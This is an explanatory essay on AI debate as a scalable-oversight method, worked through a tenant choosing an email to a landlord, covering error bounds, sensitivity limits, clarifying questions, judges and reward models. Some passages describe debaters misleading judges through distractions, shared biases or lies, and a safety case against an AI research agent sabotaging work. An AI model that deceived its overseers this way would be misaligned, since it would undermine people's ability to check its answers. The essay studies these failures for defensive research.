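The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. This rule could also reward debaters for finding a break-even weight, so neither has to claim one draft is best for everyone. If Alice says 0.45, Bob says 0.71 and the judge's final estimate is 0.50, Alice receives $0.21 - 0.05 = 0.16$ and Bob receives $-0.16$.

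Once the debaters have given different answers, one wants to push the estimate up and the other down. The second speaker has an advantage, so perfect play gives a lower estimate when the debater pushing up speaks first, and a higher one when that debater speaks second. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those from the lower estimate to the higher one. In the worst case, the debate's error is the distance from the truth to the farther of the two estimates.

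If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, either debater can reveal them all. Both estimates then equal the truth, and so does the only best answer. But if the answer depends on $N+1$ features, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum. Suppose a friendly email will work only if the landlord is in the country, reads email, can afford the repair and can find a plumber. All four are true, but each debater can reveal only three facts. The honest debater reveals three, and the opponent talks about something else. If the judge initially thought each condition extremely unlikely, the judge still thinks the fourth is, so the estimate stays near 0 although the correct answer is 1.

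A debater can also waste the opponent's turns. They might reveal that the landlord closed the email account last month, which makes Draft B look useless until the opponent reveals that the old address forwards to a new one. The judge then sees the drafts as they did before, but the opponent has one fewer turn for the facts that matter, and some distractions take several turns to answer.

Kovařík and Carey also found conditions under which short debates do well. In one version of the model, each statement reveals a single binary digit of a feature, so it halves the range of values that the feature could have. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most $L/2$, the second by at most $L/4$, and so on. The error is then at most

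$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}}$$

where $\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor$ is the square root of $N$ rounded down. If $L$ is 1, nine statements from each debater bring the error down to 1/8 or less, and 25 bring it down to 1/32 or less. A short debate can therefore be accurate if a few facts matter most and the rest matter less and less.

When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the judge can also estimate how much a debate has left out. Suppose that 10 facts bear on whether the landlord will answer a friendly email this week, and that each debater has revealed three, starting with the strongest. If the last fact from each side moved the judge's log-odds by 0.5, the four remaining facts can move the log-odds by at most 0.5 each, or 2 in total. A judge with log-odds of 3, or about 95% confidence, would still be at least 73% confident after hearing all 10 facts.

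A judge could use this kind of limit to report a range of scores. If Draft B's speed score is between 0.2 and 0.4, the break-even weight is between 0.45 and 0.56, so the tenant with a weight of 0.6 should send Draft A wherever the score falls in that range. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

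The model makes two assumptions that favor debate. It assumes that the debaters have complete knowledge of the world, whereas an assistant may never have seen the tenant's inbox. Kovařík and Carey say that debaters with incomplete information are especially relevant when questions concern human preferences. The model also assumes that the judge starts with accurate beliefs, and Kovařík and Carey leave the effect of a biased judge to later work.

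### Arguments that small errors would overturn

A debate can include every relevant fact and still end in a conclusion that one small mistake would reverse. Li and colleagues designed their protocol to reject such conclusions.

In the example of the published papers, Bob's random check works because Alice claims a comfortable majority. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support the modelling assumption and the majority is really against it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a mistake. If she instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake is enough to reverse the majority. A random pick might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure.

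Li and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. They call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob assigns each sub-claim a number $t_i$, which cannot be negative, so that the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest possible total:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

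When Alice claims 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. Bob can assign 1/17 to each of the 66, so the total is 66/17, or about 4. When she claims 50, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so Bob must assign 1 to each, and the total is 50.

Bob then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its number. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block. Their numbers add up to at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one of them. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not know which of them are false.

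Bob picks a sub-claim, and Alice must defend it by breaking it down in turn. After $d$ levels, the judge rules on the single sub-claim that remains. The chance of catching a false answer is at least $1/\rho^d$, so developers must repeat the debate to be confident in the result. With two levels and a sensitivity of $\rho = 4$, 47 repetitions are enough for a 95% chance of catching Alice. With a sensitivity of 50, the same chance takes about 7,500 repetitions. The developers therefore set a maximum sensitivity in advance, and Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds it.

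Under this rule, a true claim can lose. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice is right, but she loses unless she can find a less fragile argument. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument that depends on many fuzzy human judgments should not fail when one of them is slightly wrong. They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments and cannot examine how people reach them.

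### Near-ties between goals

Choices between drafts can be just as sensitive to small changes in the judge's scores. After the news about the unanswered emails, a tenant with a weight of 0.47 prefers Draft A by about 0.59 to 0.57. If the judge had given Draft B 0.94 for good relations rather than 0.90, the tenant would prefer it instead. Few judges could defend a difference of 0.04 in such a score. A tenant with a weight of 0.3 prefers Draft B, and the judge would have to lower the same score from 0.90 to below 0.66 to change that preference.

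By analogy with Li and colleagues' rule, a debater should be able to defeat the claim that Draft A is better for the first tenant by showing that a small change would reverse it. The assistant could then report a near-tie. This would harm the tenant less than losing with a true claim about 50 papers harms Alice, because choosing the wrong draft does little harm when the two totals are almost equal.

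That reassurance depends on having the right weight. The two drafts have similar totals at a weight of 0.47, but they are very different emails. If the tenant's weight is really 0.3, Draft A is worse for them by 0.17. So a near-tie is a good time to ask the user what matters to them, since a small correction to the weight may decide which draft is better.

Li and colleagues' proofs cover only claims whose correct answer is yes or no, so they do not extend to this use. Developers could try rewording the question as "Is Draft A at least as good as Draft B for someone who gives speed a weight of 0.6?" But the protocol also needs a simple rule for combining the sub-claims, and all parties must agree on it before the debate begins. In the example of the papers, the majority decides, but the rule for choosing between the emails includes the tenant's priorities, so somebody has to supply those first.

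### A safety case without value judgments

Buhl and colleagues avoid these difficulties by excluding questions about values. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument is that debate training would keep an agent that does AI research inside a company honest enough not to sabotage the research. They don't think developers could make this argument convincingly with current techniques. They restrict the agent to "conceptual and empirical questions" about AI research, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its working context.

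Buhl and colleagues limit the domain because of the mistakes human judges might make, and they don't claim that value questions have no correct answers. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic ones do not, so a debater might win by appealing to a bias or emotion that many judges share. The researchers expect moral and emotional biases to be less common in AI research, although they still expect errors in reasoning. They suggest that future protocols might let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

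A version of the safety case appeared on a forum for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. One commenter there distinguished more sharply between questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find and questions that have no true answer, where people must deliberate to discover what they want. The commenter put ethics in the second group and called the problem of deliberating well "totally orthogonal" to making debate work. Another commenter worried that judges would face kinds of questions they had never considered, which people can think through only slowly. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, replied that the team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the questions on which people are usually right.

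The restriction is hard to apply strictly even in research. To check a finished paper, Buhl and colleagues would ask, among other questions, whether it is informative relative to the original question. The answer depends partly on what the reader wants to do with the paper. They also acknowledge that research taste may be difficult to defend with a step-by-step argument.

The same restriction would prevent an assistant from answering much of what people ask. It could tell the tenant how long the law gives a landlord to repair the heating, but not which email to send. Dividing the work would let the assistant also report each draft's likely consequences and the break-even weight. But a judge who once had a terrible landlord may consistently overestimate how often landlords ignore friendly emails. Letting the tenant choose the weight wouldn't correct this systematic error, because it is an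 error about a fact.

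## Working out what an underspecified request means

A break-even weight helps only if the assistant can tell whether the tenant's own weight is above or below it, and the assistant can't tell that from a one-line request about broken heating. The debaters can argue about what the tenant probably wants, but how much they can settle depends on what is missing from the request.

### Facts, instructions and preferences

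Sometimes the request lacks a fact, such as how long the heating has been off. The tenant's inbox may contain the answer even if the tenant doesn't remember it.

An instruction can also be ambiguous. A tenant who asks for a "firm" email about the heating may want a stern tone, or a fixed deadline in polite words. The tenant knows which they meant, but facts about the heating won't reveal it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) quotes an old example in which two people talk about a "city scene". One expects skyscrapers, cars and smog, while the other pictures landscaped greenery.

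Or the tenant may not have a preference yet. They may never have considered whether getting the repair three days sooner is worth an awkward year with the landlord. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) notes that people sometimes start a conversation with only an imprecise idea of what they need.

Each gap calls for a different response. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent can search, ask the user or answer. At the ambiguous points, a search returns several candidates or none, and the agent has to ask the user for a clue. An assistant should likewise look up the law on repairs and ask the tenant what "firm" means. Searching and asking may not work when the user hasn't formed a preference yet.

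### What the debaters can cite

Debaters can reveal extracts from a long question as well as from a long answer, provided that they cannot falsify the extracts, as Irving and colleagues require. For example, they could quote from a tenant's chat history and old emails.

| Evidence | Example | What the judge can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The heating is "still" broken | That the word is in the request | Whether it shows impatience |
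| Earlier messages | Last week the tenant asked how to renew the lease | The message, its date and the messages around it | Whether the tenant still wants to renew |
| Stated constraints | "Don't mention the rent" | Whether each draft obeys | Whether the tenant would allow an exception |
| Past choices | In March the tenant chose the politer of two drafts | Both drafts and the choice | Whether the tenant would choose the same way now |

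Stated constraints are the easiest to use, because the judge can check each draft against them. Past choices need the most interpretation. The tenant may have chosen the politer draft in March because it was shorter, or because that email was about a dripping tap, which wasn't urgent. The opponent should be free to show the rejected draft and, if a debater quotes the only polite email out of twenty, to show the other nineteen.

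Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a rule for weighing such evidence. Their assistant keeps a probability for each thing the user might want and updates it after every message:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\cdot \pi(m_t \mid h, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible intent, $b_t(\theta)$ is its probability after message $m_t$, and $h$ is the conversation before that message. The term $\pi$ is the probability that a user with intent $\theta$ would send $m_t$. Suppose a tenant is equally likely to want a firm email or a friendly one. If 30% of tenants who want a firm email would write "still", and 20% of those who want a friendly one would, the word raises the probability that the tenant wants a firm email from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%.

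The judge can easily confirm that the tenant wrote "still". The debaters will argue about the 30% and the 20%, which are claims about tenants in general. If one debater shows that people write "still" out of habit, whatever kind of email they want, the chance goes back to 50%.

M R and colleagues measured how much a model can guess from wording alone. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as a natural request. A small language model that couldn't ask questions recovered about 15% of the hidden details. People tend to leave out what seems obvious, so real omissions may be easier to guess, but the low figure suggests that debaters would often run out of evidence.

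Evidence about the user may also protect against irrelevant influences. M R and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Nudges strongly swayed many of the models, but the effect disappeared when the models had an explicit profile of the user. A judge who knows nothing about the tenant may similarly be swayed by whichever debater writes better.

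### The coin that nobody reveals

Irving and colleagues' remark about the coin flip applies to whatever the evidence leaves unsettled. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a coin that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. When a preference is unstated, the debaters don't know the answer either, a point *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* makes about subjective questions in general. Only the tenant can say what they prefer, and if they haven't formed a preference, there is no answer yet.

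In the essay's vacation debate, the reply "You prefer too hot to too cold" works because the user is the judge and knows at once whether it is true. If a rater were judging on the user's behalf, the opponent could say that the user prefers too cold to too hot, and the rater could not check either claim. However, a rater with the right documents could confirm other claims in the debate, such as that the user has no passport or has a business call on the first day of the trip.

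Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the tenant wants a firm email. If the judge must pick one reading, the debater who argues for "firm" should win every time, and training will teach both debaters to assume that tenants like this one want a firm email. Four in ten such tenants will get the wrong email, although nobody has lied. Kovařík and Carey's scoring rule would do better, because it would score an answer of "60%" above "certainly firm". But further argument can't turn the 60% into a certainty unless it brings new evidence about this tenant.

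### Asking the user first

The rules already let a debater win by admitting ignorance and justifying it. Alice could go further and answer, "Ask the tenant first." The judge would then need to know how valuable it is to ask.

Say the tenant wants Draft A with probability 0.6 and Draft B with probability 0.4. A draft that fits is worth 1 to them, and a misfit is worth 0.2. If the assistant guesses Draft A, the expected value is

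$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If it asks and the tenant answers accurately, it can always write the right draft, which is worth 1. The question is therefore worth 0.32, and the assistant should ask if answering costs the tenant less than that in time and annoyance. M R and colleagues write the general rule as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

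where $a$ is the question, $o$ the user's answer, $y$ a draft and $U(y)$ its value to the user. The formula takes the average value of the best draft the assistant could write after hearing the answer, and subtracts the value of the best draft it could write now.

A question is useless if no answer to it would change the draft, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the tenant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore object to methods that choose whichever question removes the most uncertainty.

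Bob could argue against asking by producing a draft that suits both kinds of tenant, such as the polite email with a repair date. If that draft is worth 0.8 to either of them, the question is worth only 0.2. He might also argue that the tenant's answer would be unreliable. If the tenant names the draft they would be better off with only 80% of the time, following their answer is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$, which is only 0.16 more than guessing Draft A. At 60%, asking is no better than guessing. A question about a preference the tenant has barely considered could easily be this unhelpful.

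Bob's best argument may be that the tenant will read the draft before sending it. If the assistant guesses wrong, the tenant only has to ask for another version. Suppose we score that effort at 0.10 and the effort of answering a question at 0.05. The assistant guesses wrong 40% of the time, so corrections take an average effort of 0.04. That is less than 0.05, so the assistant should write the draft without asking. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, when simulated users could easily correct an answer, the system often concluded that asking first had no benefit. The argument fails if the assistant sends the email itself, since the tenant can't correct an email the landlord has already read. It also fails if the tenant wouldn't notice the problem in the draft.

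Users also differ in how much a clarifying question burdens them. Zhang and Choi say in *Clarify When Necessary* that whether to ask depends on how much the user values speed over care and on whether one reading is clearly the most likely. A rater judging the debate does not have to answer the question, so they may overlook the burden on the user and favor "ask first" too often.

### Training models to ask

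Ordinary training seems to discourage clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models rarely ask them because raters compare single responses. A rater can't see where a question would lead, so a complete answer looks better even when it assumes too much.

Zhang and colleagues therefore continued each conversation before choosing the better response. They used factual questions that different people had answered differently. Simulated users, one for each of those answers, replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. The training favored whichever first response led to the expected answer for the most users, with ties going to the direct answer. Zhang and colleagues measured success with F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong answers. For three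 small models that always asked, F1 was 4.4 to 5.0 points higher than with methods that did not look ahead.

Learning when to ask was harder. One model that could choose between asking and answering matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random with the same proportion of direct answers.

CollabLLM trains a model to look ahead in longer conversations. Its reward combines the quality of the final result, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with either this model or one of two versions without the training. They report that the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Everyone had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant, so the study doesn't show whether people would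 choose to put up with its questions.

In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But it also answered fewer clear questions directly, 72.3% compared with 90.4% before. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information. Before reinforcement learning, a model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) that asks about missing details in software issues also requested information it had already been given.

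M R and colleagues ran a study in which 76 participants completed 456 rounds of looking at a photograph and trying to get an assistant to reproduce it. Participants could stop answering the assistant's questions whenever they liked. With an untrained model, they answered an average of 4.90 questions per round. With a model trained to recover hidden details from simulated users, they answered 2.81, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got images closer to the photograph. However, they exchanged more words with the trained model, because its questions were longer and drew longer answers. When the trained models had to decide when to stop asking simulated users questions, they stopped too early and missed details that further questions would have recovered.

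A model may not need special training to ask questions if it can estimate how useful each question would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system does this by simulating the user's possible answers. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about one fifth as many. General-purpose reasoning models did worse and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

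Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions. The paper uses separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking a useful question. The first depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and the second measures how much more likely the correct answer becomes once the model has the user's reply.

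### Debating whether a request is ambiguous

None of these training methods uses debate. In *MAC* (2025), several agents work out which of them should question the user, but they don't argue before a judge. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) comes closer. Three small models were given instructions for a robot, such as to move "a few" red blocks. The lead model declared the instruction clear or proposed a question, and the other two agreed or objected. The leader then revised its proposal, for up to five rounds. With no judge and no reward for winning, this resembled a committee more than debate in Irving and colleagues' sense.

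The committee raised the rate at which Mistral-7B recognised ambiguity from 28.3% to 76.7%, and Llama3-8B's from 13.3% to 40.0%. But Gemma2-9B's fell from 80.0% to 48.3%, perhaps because the weaker models persuaded it to abandon correct answers. Even the gains are hard to interpret, because Davila and colleagues tested only instructions that they had made ambiguous, so a model that called every instruction ambiguous would have scored 100%. Some of the ambiguities were also slight. For example, few people would want a robot to ask what "crimson block" meant when the blocks on the table were red, yellow and green.

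A competitive version would need clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, and a penalty for each question. Alice could then lose by proposing a question whose answer is already in the tenant's messages.

### When the user has not decided

Most of this training relies on simulated users who already have an answer to reveal. Participants in M R and colleagues' study could look at the photograph throughout, and the researchers say that uncertain or changing preferences need further experiments. If the assistant asked the tenant how much weight to give speed, the tenant would probably make up a number.

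The debate about consequences could help the assistant ask an easier question, such as "A firm email will probably get the heating fixed sooner, but you may lose some goodwill. Is that worth it to you?" The tenant can answer yes or no without giving a number.

The wording of a question matters more when the tenant hasn't settled on a preference. An undecided tenant might answer differently if told that the email "may cost you some goodwill" than if told it "may antagonise your landlord", so the opposing debater should have a chance to object before the tenant sees the question. One participant in the CollabLLM study praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that questions can help people form preferences. But Wu and colleagues measured how participants felt at the end of the conversation, and a tenant might feel differently about the email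 a week later.

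## Who judges on the user's behalf

A good clarifying question can help the tenant form a preference, but somebody still has to read the debate and choose a draft. The tenant has the best claim to that role, but training requires far more verdicts than users will provide, so developers also need other people or models to judge.

| Judge | What the verdict measures | How it can depart from the user's interest |
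|---|---|---|
| The user | Which draft the user prefers after hearing the arguments | The user may get a fact wrong or choose in anger |
| A rater | Which draft a paid stranger prefers, or thinks the user would | The rater has different priorities and doesn't live with the result |
| A panel | What a group decides by vote or discussion | The user may disagree with the group |
| A model imitating the user | Which draft the model predicts the user would choose | The model may have little evidence, or old evidence |
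| A model applying written principles | How well each draft meets the principles | The principles may omit what matters to this user |

### What each judge knows

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described how, even after training has finished, users can judge a few debates on a question they care about and learn why one answer wins, instead of taking the debaters' first answer. This would suit a tenant who is still making up their mind.

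Users are not always good judges, though. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, suggests that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. Biased judges who are willing to correct their bias may reach unbiased verdicts, while those who enjoy having it confirmed may end up more biased. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below. A tenant who is furious with the landlord might be below the threshold now but above it after calming down.

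A rater is probably calmer than the tenant but knows less about the situation. The essay describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so couldn't correct it. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. A rater might similarly assume the landlord is a large company when the tenant rents from an aunt. If raters had to state their assumptions about the tenant, the debaters could correct any that were wrong.

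A model that imitates the tenant raises a different problem. Irving worries that if a judge must reach human level before anyone can train the debaters, developers will have to align the judge first. Likewise, if a model could predict exactly which draft the tenant would choose after hearing everything, the debate would be unnecessary. Debate is more useful if the model has information about the tenant's priorities but not about the facts. That information might show that the tenant values goodwill, for example, but not that the landlord has changed email address.

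Users can read written principles and object to them. But a judge can't tell from a principle such as "be polite and effective" how much politeness to give up for a faster repair. "Serve the user's goals" is no better, because the judge still has to find out how much each goal matters to the user.

### Three questions to ask the judge

The verdict also depends on whose priorities the judge is instructed to apply. Once the landlord has left two emails unanswered, the faster option wins if speed has a weight above about 0.45. If a rater would give speed a weight of 0.8 and the tenant would give it 0.3, a judge instructed to use the rater's weight would choose the faster option even though the tenant would not.

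- **"Which do you prefer?"** The rater chooses Draft A, the firm one, because 0.8 is above the break-even weight.
- **"Which would this user prefer?"** If the rater reads the tenant's messages correctly, they choose Draft B, the friendly one.
- **"Which would this user endorse after reflection?"** The answer depends on why the tenant gives speed so little weight. If they wrongly believe that the landlord can evict anyone who complains, learning the law might raise their weight to 0.5, and Draft A would be better.

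Asking raters what they prefer lets their own tastes influence the verdict. Asking them what the user prefers makes them guess instead, but the user can later confirm or correct the guess. Asking what the user would prefer on reflection can also correct the user's own mistakes, but that guess is much harder to check, because a losing debater can always claim that the user would agree after enough thought.

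A judge can limit this by requiring the debater to name the fact or argument that would change the tenant's mind. The assistant can then show the tenant that fact or argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly distinguishes asking "Do you prefer A or B?" from asking it "in light of argument S". Irving and Askell expect that the direct question may give less accurate answers because it mostly captures quick, intuitive judgments.

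Their example of a bias that argument might correct comes from a hiring study in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with black-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. In a debate about a candidate, an opponent could tell the judge to ignore the name and look at the experience. Many judges would disown this error once someone pointed it out. But a rater who likes blunt emails has a different taste from the tenant, and more reflection won't remove that difference.

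### Doubts about reflective equilibrium

To answer the question about reflection, the judge has to estimate the user's reflective equilibrium. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Irving called this a limit that developers can aim for but won't reach. Nobody can think about an email forever, so debate is meant to find the few arguments that would matter most if they could.

However, it isn't clear that every person has such a view. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* quotes the economist Robert Sugden's objection to treating a human as a rational being trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". People use many parts of the brain to make moral judgments, and reasoning plays only a limited role. If so, the draft a tenant settles on might depend on whether they hear first about the cold flat or about the lease, even after long reflection.

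Irving and Askell also note that the right answer can depend on a community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right thing may be to return at least half. Researchers can learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. How blunt an email can be without giving offence also varies from place to place, and a rater from another country could get it wrong even after years of thought.

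Irving also has doubts about relying on reflection for larger decisions. He said on the podcast that he would not trust reflective equilibrium "applied incautiously" and would reject its advice if it told humanity to lock in its present values forever. He hopes debaters will be able to win by arguing that some questions are too dangerous to settle yet. An email matters much less, but a judge takes a similar risk by overruling the tenant's stated wishes in favour of what the judge imagines the tenant would want after reflection. It is safer to correct mistakes the tenant would recognise and leave the remaining choice to them.

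### Arguments that hold for every user

If Draft A cites the wrong law, the judge can reject it without knowing the tenant's priorities. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon developed a way to identify such verdicts in legal and moral disputes. He extended an earlier model by Phan Minh Dung, which records a set of arguments and which ones attack which. To this he added the value each argument promotes and the audience's ranking of those values.

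One of his examples is a dispute about raising income tax. One person says that a rise would promote equality, and another says that it would fail to reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other has a point and still keep their own view, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. An attack therefore succeeds only if the audience doesn't rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's:

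$$a \text{ defeats } b \iff a \text{ attacks } b \ \text{ and not } \ \mathrm{val}(b) \succ \mathrm{val}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{val}(a)$ is the value that argument $a$ promotes, and $\succ$ means that the audience ranks one value above another. An attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds.

Now take three arguments about the landlord email.

| Argument | Value | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
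| F: Send the firm draft, because a deadline will bring a faster repair | Speed | P |
| P: Send the friendly draft, because a deadline would sour the relationship | Good relations | F |
| L: The firm draft cites the wrong law, so the landlord can dismiss it | Speed | F |

Without L, F defeats P if the tenant ranks speed higher, and P defeats F if they rank good relations higher. Bench-Capon calls arguments like these "subjectively acceptable", meaning they hold for some rankings but not others. If the tenant has no ranking, both attacks succeed, and the tenant can consistently accept either argument but not both.

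L changes this because it promotes the same value as F, so its attack on F succeeds for every tenant. With F defeated, no remaining argument defeats P. L and P are now "objectively acceptable", because they hold however the tenant ranks speed and good relations. If the assistant corrects the citation, L no longer applies, and the choice depends on the tenant's ranking again.

Different priorities can also lead to the same conclusion in less obvious ways. Suppose three arguments attack one another in a circle. S1 and S2 promote speed, and G promotes good relations. S1 attacks S2, S2 attacks G, and G attacks S1. A tenant who ranks good relations higher accepts G because S2's attack on it fails. A tenant who ranks speed higher accepts S1 because G's attack on it fails. S1 then defeats S2, which leaves G without an effective attacker. Both tenants accept G, though for different reasons, so a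 judge who can follow this doesn't need to ask which tenant they are judging for.

The method depends on which value each argument is assigned. A debater could relabel "the landlord may not renew the lease" as an argument about security instead of good relations, and the tenant might rank security much higher. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) reports an earlier finding that people tend to assign the same or similar values to the same argument, which suggests that judges could often catch such relabeling. Some arguments serve several values at once, but *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) assigns each argument only one, for simplicity.

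A ranking also leaves out how much is at stake. Under Bench-Capon's rule, if a tenant ranks speed above good relations, an argument about getting the repair one hour sooner can defeat an argument about losing the landlord's goodwill for years. The weighted scores handle that case better. The framework is most useful before anyone sets the weights, when it can separate the conclusions every tenant can accept from those that require asking the particular tenant.

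### One reward for users who disagree

Training creates a further problem when judges don't know which user they are judging for. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives. The tenant's priorities and the rater's identity are both hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model, given enough comparisons of every pair, ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to each of the others, on average.

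Suppose the assistant also writes Draft C, a rambling version of the friendly email. Of every 100 raters, 55 rank the drafts A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Everyone agrees that C is worse than B.

| Draft | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (firm) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (friendly) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (rambling) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

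A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives B the highest score. If raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores predict that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although only 45% do. Without C, an email that no rater ranks first, A would score higher than B, and a model trained with these scores would learn to write A instead.

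Debate before randomly chosen raters gives a different answer. Suppose the raters have heard all the relevant facts and vote for the draft they would send themselves. A debater who names A wins 55% of the time against either alternative, so training teaches both debaters to name A. This result doesn't depend on C, but the other 45% of raters rank A last. Only they rank B first, though nobody ranks it last.

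These comparisons can't show which result is better overall. In a town where everyone gives their favourite draft a score of 1, those who prefer A might give B 0.9, while the others give A only 0.1. B would then average 0.945 and A 0.595. In another town, favourites might also score 1, but those who prefer A give B only 0.2, while the others give A 0.8. A would then average 0.91 and B 0.56. Raters in both towns could rank the three drafts in exactly the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of the average scores.

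One example is a chatbot that advises high school students about university. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it may leave poorer students unaware of money they need.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 36 of the 55 raters who prefer A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 54.5%, and A wins with 55%. These raters don't want C sent, but ranking it above B helps A win.

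Combining raters does less harm when they disagree only because some make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the reward model still ranks the options by their average value. So a reward model can tolerate raters who sometimes misread an email, but it can't give two groups with different priorities what each wants.

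One proposal is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. This was tested on a dataset in which raters had compared half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't indicate which criterion they had used. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% in the mixed data, a drop that showed raters had been judging by different criteria.

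Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each response by the low end of its range. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at predicting which of two ordinary responses raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring the landlord email drafts this way would favour B, since nobody ranks it last. But a wide range of scores shows only that people disagree about a draft, so the assistant would still have to ask this tenant which group they belong to.

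### Model judges on questions without consensus

Model judges could in principle declare a tie when people disagree like this. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using about 900 questions with two defensible answers. These included moral dilemmas, political controversies, cultural norms and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where the researchers had people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer.

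Five models answered the questions directly, with a neutral answer available. They also judged short written cases for each side, either by choosing between them or by scoring each one separately. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy judged and could declare a tie. The table gives the percentage of neutral verdicts on matters of taste.

| Model | Answering directly | Choosing between two cases | Judging a debate |
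|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0 | 5.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 22.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0 | 0.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0 | 26.7 | 66.0 |

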